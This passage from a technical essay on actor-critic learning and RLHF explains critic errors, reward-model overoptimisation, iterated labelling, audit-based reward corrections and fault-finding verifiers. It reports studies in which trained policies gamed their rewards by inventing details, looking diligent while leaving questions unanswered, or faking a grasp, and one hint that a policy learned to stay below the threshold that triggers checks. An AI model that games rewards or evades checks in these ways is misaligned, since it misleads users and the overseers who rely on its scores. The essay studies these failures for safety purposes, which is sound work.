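E[ (m(s)w − g(s))² ]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

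E[ m(s) × m(s)w ] = E[ m(s) × g(s) ]

The left side is the actor's update with the critic's slope, and the right side is the update with the true slope. They are equal even if the critic is wrong in every state.

For example, suppose the policy visits two states equally often, with m equal to 1 and 2 and true slopes of 4 and −1. The best w is 0.4, so the critic's slopes are 0.4 and 0.8. Both are badly wrong, and the second has the wrong sign. But the average update is (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1, the same as the true gradient, (1 × 4 + 2 × (−1))/2 = 1. The errors cancel because the actor has only one parameter and cannot adjust the two states separately.

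The environment does not provide g(s), so Silver and colleagues fitted their critics to values, which satisfies the condition only approximately. The guarantee also requires refitting the critic whenever the actor changes, because m and g both change with the actor. A large network trained on a buffer of old data meets neither requirement exactly.

#### Training on slopes

*How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (D'Oro and Jaśkowski, 2020) uses a learned model to provide the missing slopes. Because the model is differentiable, the algorithm can calculate how the critic's target changes with small changes in the action, and it trains the critic to match that slope as well as the target's value.

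Suppose a model predicts a reward of −a² and a next state of s + a, and the value of the next state is three times its position. With γ = 0.9, the target is

−a² + 2.7(s + a)

and its slope is −2a + 2.7, or 0.7 at a = 1. The critic gets this slope from a single stored state, without comparing noisy returns from different actions. But the calculation uses the slopes of the model and of the next state's predicted value, and either may be wrong even where the predictions themselves are nearly correct. The slope label is therefore less noisy than one estimated from returns, but also less directly tied to the environment.

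### Fresh rollouts from thousands of simulations

Another way to reduce the mismatch between the data and the current actor is to discard old experience and collect large amounts of new experience. *Practical Critic Gradient based Actor Critic for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gurumurthy, Manchester and Kolter, 2023) takes this approach, using simulators that run thousands of copies of a robot at once. Its algorithm, CGAC, used 4,096 copies on three tasks and 16,384 on a task with a robot hand. CGAC trains the critic on recent rollouts, with targets that combine several measured rewards, and uses the critic's gradient to update the actor.

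CGAC still uses the minimum of two critics' predictions in both the target and the actor's objective. It also runs a slowly changing average of the actor in the environment, because a few bad updates could make many simulated robots fall at once, leaving the critic with thousands of nearly identical states. Removing this averaging made training less stable, while removing the averaging of the critics had only a small effect. The reported ablations do not remove the minimum, so they do not show whether fresh data had made it unnecessary. The later algorithm REPPO uses only one critic.

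CGAC reached higher returns than PPO and SAC on all four tasks in experiments with five random seeds. Its largest advantage was on a humanoid with 152 muscle controls, where it converged within one to two hours, while PPO had not converged after nine. The critic's slope estimates how the return changes with each of the 152 controls, while the return from one sampled action gives the actor information about only one direction.

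Gurumurthy and colleagues also found that, on a simpler humanoid, the critic's slopes had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than score-based gradient estimates throughout training. They note that the slopes could still be wrong, because they could not measure the bias. CGAC learned more slowly than PPO at first, which they attribute to highly biased slopes from a poorly trained critic. The critic needed time before its slopes were useful, even with thousands of fresh transitions at every step.

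### A critic that takes the policy as input

Fresh data are also necessary because the correct values change with the actor. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces this need with a critic that takes the policy as an input, along with the state and action. This critic can keep what it learned about past actors, which an ordinary critic has to replace with the values of the new one. It can then use the differences between past actors to predict a new actor's values before it has much data from that actor.

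Their theory gives a rule for when old data are no longer sufficient. The rule compares the features that matter under the current policy with those in the data. In the simplest case, with a single feature φ, the comparison is

C = E[φ² under the current policy] / E[φ² in the data]

and part of the bound on the critic's squared error is proportional to C. Suppose φ is 1 for an action that the current policy always takes and 0 for all others. If the action makes up 0.25 per cent of the data, C is 400. If new experience raises its share to 10 per cent, C falls to 10. Data on actions with φ = 0 do not lower C at all. When C passes a set limit, the algorithm starts collecting data with the current policy. A separate check limits how far the actor can move before the algorithm refits the critic.

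Bai and colleagues also built a neural version that does not take the minimum of two critics, and they report strong performance on the full series of dog and humanoid tasks. The convergence proof assumes a critic that is linear in its features, so it does not cover this version.

The proof also assumes that the error in the policy gradient is at most a constant κ times the critic's error. This is a substantial assumption because, as in the regression example, data that determine a value well can leave its slope almost unknown. For a critic with sharp, narrow errors, κ may have to be very large, and the bound on the squared gradient error can grow with κ².

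## What new rollouts can correct in a preference reward model

In the control tasks described so far, the environment provided the reward. No instrument measures whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, so developers train a neural network, called a preference reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. Training a policy against this score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Every answer in a new rollout still gets a reward, but it comes from the reward model, which has errors of its own.

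### From comparisons to scores

To collect training data, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score R, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Training lowers the average of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the choice the rater made. Suppose the model scores A at 5 and B at 4, which gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. In the second case, a training step lowers A's score and raises B's.

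Comparisons between responses to the same prompt depend only on the difference between their scores, so scores of 105 and 104 fit as well as 5 and 4. Comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the scores, which can even vary from prompt to prompt. An error in this level, like an error in a baseline, doesn't change which responses the policy is trained to favor.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and Atari players. Raters compared clips one or two seconds long. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards the model predicted for its steps. On Atari, an actor-critic algorithm learned from the predicted rewards without seeing the game's score.

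A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward model scores the finished answer. Training usually maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy and π₀ is the language model before RLHF. The second term lowers the reward for answers that training has made more likely. On average it equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model has data.

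### Two learned evaluators

PPO, the usual algorithm for this training, also has a critic, which predicts from an unfinished answer what reward the finished one will get. Two learned functions therefore stand between the policy and the human raters. Leaving out the KL penalty, the critic's total error is

critic − human judgement = (critic − reward-model score) + (reward-model score − human judgement)

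Suppose the critic predicts 6 for an answer that is almost complete, the reward model scores the finished answer at 5, and a careful human judge would give it 2. Of the total error of 4, 1 comes from the critic and 3 from the reward model. Refitting the critic on new rollouts scored by the reward model lowers its prediction from 6 to 5, which removes the critic's error. The reward model's error stays at 3 however many rollouts the policy produces, because none of them contains a human judgement.

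Refitting can even increase the total error. If the critic had started at 3, its prediction would have been only 1 above the human judgement. Training on the reward model's score would raise the prediction to 5 and the total error to 3.

Critic error also does less harm here than in DDPG, because PPO uses its critic mainly as a baseline and does not follow the critic's slope. Even if the critic predicts every score correctly, the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. The score can then keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation also occurs when developers generate several answers and select the one with the highest score. Critic error cannot explain that result, because the procedure has no critic.

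Corrective feedback thus works for the critic but not for the reward model. The policy searches for answers that the reward model overrates, as adversarial training requires, but nobody supplies the correct labels for them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a method that seeks out a model's largest errors, and notes that in RLHF the size of an error is unknown, so human feedback has to be used in its place.

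### Training against a fixed reward model

Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that collected human comparisons only at the beginning of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They found that continuing to collect comparisons during training improved performance and prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

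Five years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect systematically. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which were used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Policies were then trained against a proxy, and the gold model scored their answers. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

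With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, and all of the gain has gone when d reaches 12.2. Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline less severe. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

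### Which errors the policy exploits

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain in a reward model's score is real. Their policies and reward models had one to two billion parameters, and the average of two larger reward models served as the gold standard. After putting all scores on a common scale, they calculated

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score)/(gain in reward-model score)

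The unbacked share is the fraction of the rise in the reward model's score that is not matched by a rise in the gold score. If the reward model's score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40 per cent. After 600 training steps, it was between 41 and 66 per cent for four combinations of policy and reward model. In one run, it grew from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. Their algorithm had no critic because it compared each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

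Both reward models in these runs were 79.8 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons, but policies exploited them in opposite ways. The reward model built on the language model Qwen gave higher scores to confident details. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, policies trained against it invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 83 and 95 per cent for the two original models.

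The other reward model, built on Llama, gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent, such as those explaining how to look up an answer. Policies trained against it invented details in only 17 and 30 per cent of cases, but they left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 per cent.

Some large reward-model errors had little effect on the policies. Both reward models gave an answer about the same score whether or not it repeated a mistake the user had suggested, while the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for answers that did. Training hardly changed how often the policies adopted users' mistakes. It moves a policy towards answers with higher scores, and because the scores here were almost equal, it neither encouraged nor discouraged repeating the mistakes.

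A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to what a policy will exploit. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reversed a reward function's ranking of either the best or the worst answers. When the ranking of the best answers was wrong, the policy could look acceptable near its starting point, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further away. Ranking good answers correctly was enough to guide training. Labels are therefore likely to be most valuable for answers that already score highly, which the policy also moves towards.

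### Labelling the policy's own answers

To reduce the reward model's error, someone has to judge the answers that the policy now writes. Suppose the reward model scores one of these answers at 5, a careful judge scores it at 2, and both score a plainer answer at 4. The reward model predicts that raters will prefer the overrated answer with probability 0.73. If raters choose according to the judge's scores, they will prefer the plainer one with probability 0.88. Training the reward model on enough of these choices reverses the order of its two scores, so the reward no longer favors the overrated answer.

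More training on old comparisons does not have this effect. Gao and colleagues found that training on the same data four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. Wang and colleagues raised the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 80,000, which lowered the unbacked share from 42 to 25 and then 17 per cent. They measured this share by selecting the best of 64 answers, without training the policy.

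#### Several rounds of labelling

In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly label the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that the distances add up, and that a and b stay the same after each retraining. The final gold score is then

k × (d/k) × (a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

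so iteration adds bd log k. In the earlier example with d = 12.2, a single round brings no net gain, two rounds bring 3.4, three bring 5.4 and four bring 6.8. Each extra round adds less than the one before. The term with a stays as it was, and Gao and colleagues associate it with a kind of error that iteration doesn't reduce: noise in the proxy, which leads training to select answers that were partly just lucky.

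In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, again with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model learned from the choices. In most versions, policy training then restarted from the original language model.

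The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains diminished after the third, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. At large distances from the original policy (a KL divergence above about 200), the gold score became negative in the first round but stayed positive in the final rounds of the iterated methods that restarted the policy. Even in later rounds, the proxy and gold score distributions moved apart again once the policy was far enough from the original. Retraining corrected the reward model on answers similar to those the last policy had written, but the next policy could write answers unlike them.

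Wolf and colleagues found that training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds brought no clear gain over using the newest alone. When they continued training the previous policy instead of restarting, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a newer reward model. They attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers.

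#### Putting gold labels directly into the reward

Wang and colleagues also tried correcting the reward without retraining the reward model. During training, they checked a random share of the answers. A checked answer received its gold score instead of the reward model's score, minus a penalty if the reward model had overrated it by more than a tolerance.

The answer that the reward model scores 5 and the check scores 2 is overrated by 3. With a tolerance of 1 and a fine of 5 per unit, it receives 2 − 5 × 2 = −8 if it is checked. If 20 per cent of answers are checked, its average reward is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−8) = 2.4. Checking 2 per cent of answers and fining them ten times as much gives an average of 2.9. The plainer answer receives 4, so it is the better choice on average under both rules. But with eight answers per prompt, at least one answer is checked for 83 per cent of prompts under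 the first rule and only 15 per cent under the second.

The difference mattered in practice. Separate judge models compared the trained policies' answers with those of the original model:

| Change to the reward | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Check 2% of answers, with severe fines | 67.2% |
| Check 20% of answers, with mild fines | 71.4% |
| Check answers on which two reward models disagree | 73.1% |
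| Use the lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |
| Penalise long answers | 60.4% |

Taking the lower of two reward models' scores, as TD3 does with its two critics' estimates, adds no new labels, and here it did worse than leaving the reward alone. The checks that did best per run also used more labels than planned, because the two reward models disagreed more often as the policy changed. Wang and colleagues found a hint that this policy had learned to stay just below the level of disagreement that triggered a check, but the difference from random checks was within the margin of error.

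### How comparisons differ from returns

The gold models in these experiments could label any answer immediately. Human comparisons are much scarcer. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed three to five seconds to compare two short clips, and they gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions with the environment. Text answers take longer to judge. Each of Wang and colleagues' training runs produced 600 × 64 × 8 = 307,200 answers. Comparing these as 153,600 pairs, at a minute per pair, would take raters 2,560 hours. The reward model scores every answer, so the policy gets far more information about the reward model than the reward model gets about human judgement.

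Developers therefore have to choose which pairs to label. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and asked people to compare the pairs on which the predictors' outputs differed most. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

A single comparison also contains little information. It records which answer won but not by how much, and raters make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that raters choose at random 10 per cent of the time. Even without such mistakes, estimating a score difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 127 independent comparisons of the same pair. A reward model needs fewer comparisons of each pair because it combines comparisons of many different answers, just as a critic combines returns from many states. Both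 can therefore carry errors from one case to another.

Comparisons are relative, so they can miss a flaw that both answers share. Suppose the policy has learned to put invented references into every answer, and the reward model adds 3 points for them. If raters compare two of the policy's answers, the extra points cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the raters' choice depends on other differences between the answers. A pair in which only one answer has invented references would reveal the error, and the answer without them could come from an older policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, both answers came from the current policy, which may be one reason some overoptimisation remained.

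Raters can also be wrong about what they see. Gao and colleagues cite an example from Christiano and colleagues, in which a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the mistake. Suppose the overrated answer deserves a 2 but a hurried rater would give it a 4. New labels can lower its score from 5 to 4, but the remaining error of 2 is in the labels themselves. Experiments with a gold model cannot detect this kind of error, because the gold model's choices count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, and it also applies to Wolf and colleagues' results.

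### Checking one claim at a time

Some qualities of an answer can be checked without asking for an overall preference. *RLAC* (2025) proposes a method in which a second language model reads the answer and names one point on which the answer probably fails, such as a date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An external validator checks only that point. If it finds an error, the second model gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The paper calls the second model a critic, but "fault-finder" is clearer here because the model does not predict returns.

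For biographies, the validator compares the named fact with Wikipedia. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9 per cent of its stated facts were correct after training with RLAC. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7 per cent and took 438,949 checks, compared with 76,800 for RLAC. Training against a fixed preference reward model gave 72.3 per cent.

The paper also compared a fault-finder that kept learning with one that stayed fixed. This comparison used a smaller writer, and the table gives the average number of facts per biography:

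| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Fixed fault-finder | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Learning fault-finder | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Validator with random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

The writer trained with the fixed fault-finder had the highest share of correct facts, but partly because it stated fewer facts. With the learning fault-finder, the number of correct facts rose. Late in training, about 81 per cent of the facts that the fixed fault-finder flagged as wrong were correct. This was hardly better than picking facts at random, since 82.5 per cent of all facts in the test biographies were correct. For the learning fault-finder the figure was about 60 per cent, so it still found errors about twice as often as random picking would have.

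On programming tasks, the share of the fixed fault-finder's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds, while the learning version's share stayed above 39 per cent. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, the writer trained with the fixed version finished at 92.1 per cent and the one trained with the learning version at 93.3 per cent. The difference is two problems, which is weak evidence that the learning version produced a better writer.

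The condition with random verdicts is the most informative for the comparison with adversarial training. The fault-finder still searched for faults and both models still trained, but the labels were unrelated to the facts, and the writer became slightly less accurate than before training. Correct labels were therefore essential. RLAC can obtain them more easily than a preference reward model can, but only for qualities a validator can check, such as the accuracy of a biography. An accurate biography can still be dull or leave out what matters most.

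### Is a return "ground truth"?

*RLAC* describes the validator's verdicts as ground truth, and researchers often use the same term for measured returns. A return is the true total of the rewards the program gave, but those rewards may not express what the designer wanted. Refitting the critic does not affect whether they do.

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it picks up dust, and it can also empty its dust bag onto the floor. Cleaning the room properly earns a return of 8. Repeatedly emptying the bag and picking up the same dust earns 1 on every second step, which gives a return of about 50 with a discount factor of 0.99. At first the critic predicts a return of only 5 for emptying the bag, so the robot cleans. If the robot tries this cycle often enough while exploring, the measured returns raise the critic's prediction towards 50, and the robot learns to keep emptying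 the bag instead of cleaning the room.

The robot's behaviour has become worse because the critic has become more accurate. While the critic underestimated the reward for the trick, the robot was less likely to use it, so the badly specified reward did less harm. The same can happen in RLHF when a critic that has underrated a flattering or overconfident answer learns to predict the reward model's high score for it.

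In the biography experiments, the same fact-checking method provided the training signal and the final score, so the evaluation could not reveal errors in the checker that the writing model had learned to exploit. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate judge models once gold scores were part of the training reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends testing the final system with human judgements not used in its training.

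### What a remaining error permits

No practical amount of labelling makes a reward model perfect, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a theorem about the consequences. The theorem concerns two ways of evaluating policies, such as the average score from a reward model and the average human judgement. Under its assumptions, there is always a pair of policies for which the two evaluations disagree about which is better, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

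The assumptions are as follows:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and every state is reachable.
- The discount factor is below 1.
- Each evaluation is the expected return under some reward function and some model of the environment.
- The set of available policies contains an open region, which means that around some policy, every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities gives another available policy.

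For the theorem to apply to RLHF, a fixed function of the answer must also be able to represent human judgement. The theorem does not cover learned critics in general, because a critic's predictions may not equal the returns from any reward function. Differences that leave the ranking unchanged, such as doubling every score or adding a constant, don't count as errors.

The proof uses the direction in which a small change to the policy raises each evaluation fastest. If the two directions differ at some policy, there is a change that raises one evaluation and lowers the other. For example, if the direction is (2, 1) for the reward model and (1, −1) for human judgement, a small step along (0, 1) raises the reward model's score and lowers the human judgement by the same amount. If the directions agree everywhere, the two evaluations rank policies the same way.

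The theorem guarantees only that a harmful change exists, not that training will make one. When human judgement points along (1, −1), a step along the reward model's own direction, (2, 1), changes human judgement in proportion to 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, which is an improvement. If human judgement later points along (−1, 0.5), the same step changes it in proportion to 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5, and further training makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues' curves, which rise and then fall, fit this pattern.

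The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, because it assumes that the available policies fill an open region, and theirs don't. A model with a few billion parameters can't independently adjust the probability of every token after every possible text, since there are far more texts than parameters. The argument about directions still works for the model's own parameters, but only at points where the two directions differ.

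In practice, the size of the disagreement matters more than whether one exists. The paper shows that the possible damage from errors in a learned model of the environment grows quickly with the planning horizon. Let δ be the most probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's simpler bound rules out only disagreements in which the two evaluations rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by more than 10,000δ. Even if δ is 0.0001, this allows a disagreement of up to 1, although the true maximum may be smaller.

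If a reward model scores whole answers and its score is never more than e away from the human judgement, each policy's average score is also within e of its average human judgement. A policy that scores higher on average than another can therefore be worse by human judgement by at most 2e, or 0.2 when e = 0.1. But the error has to stay within e for every answer the policy might learn to write, and a low average error on labelled comparisons doesn't establish that.
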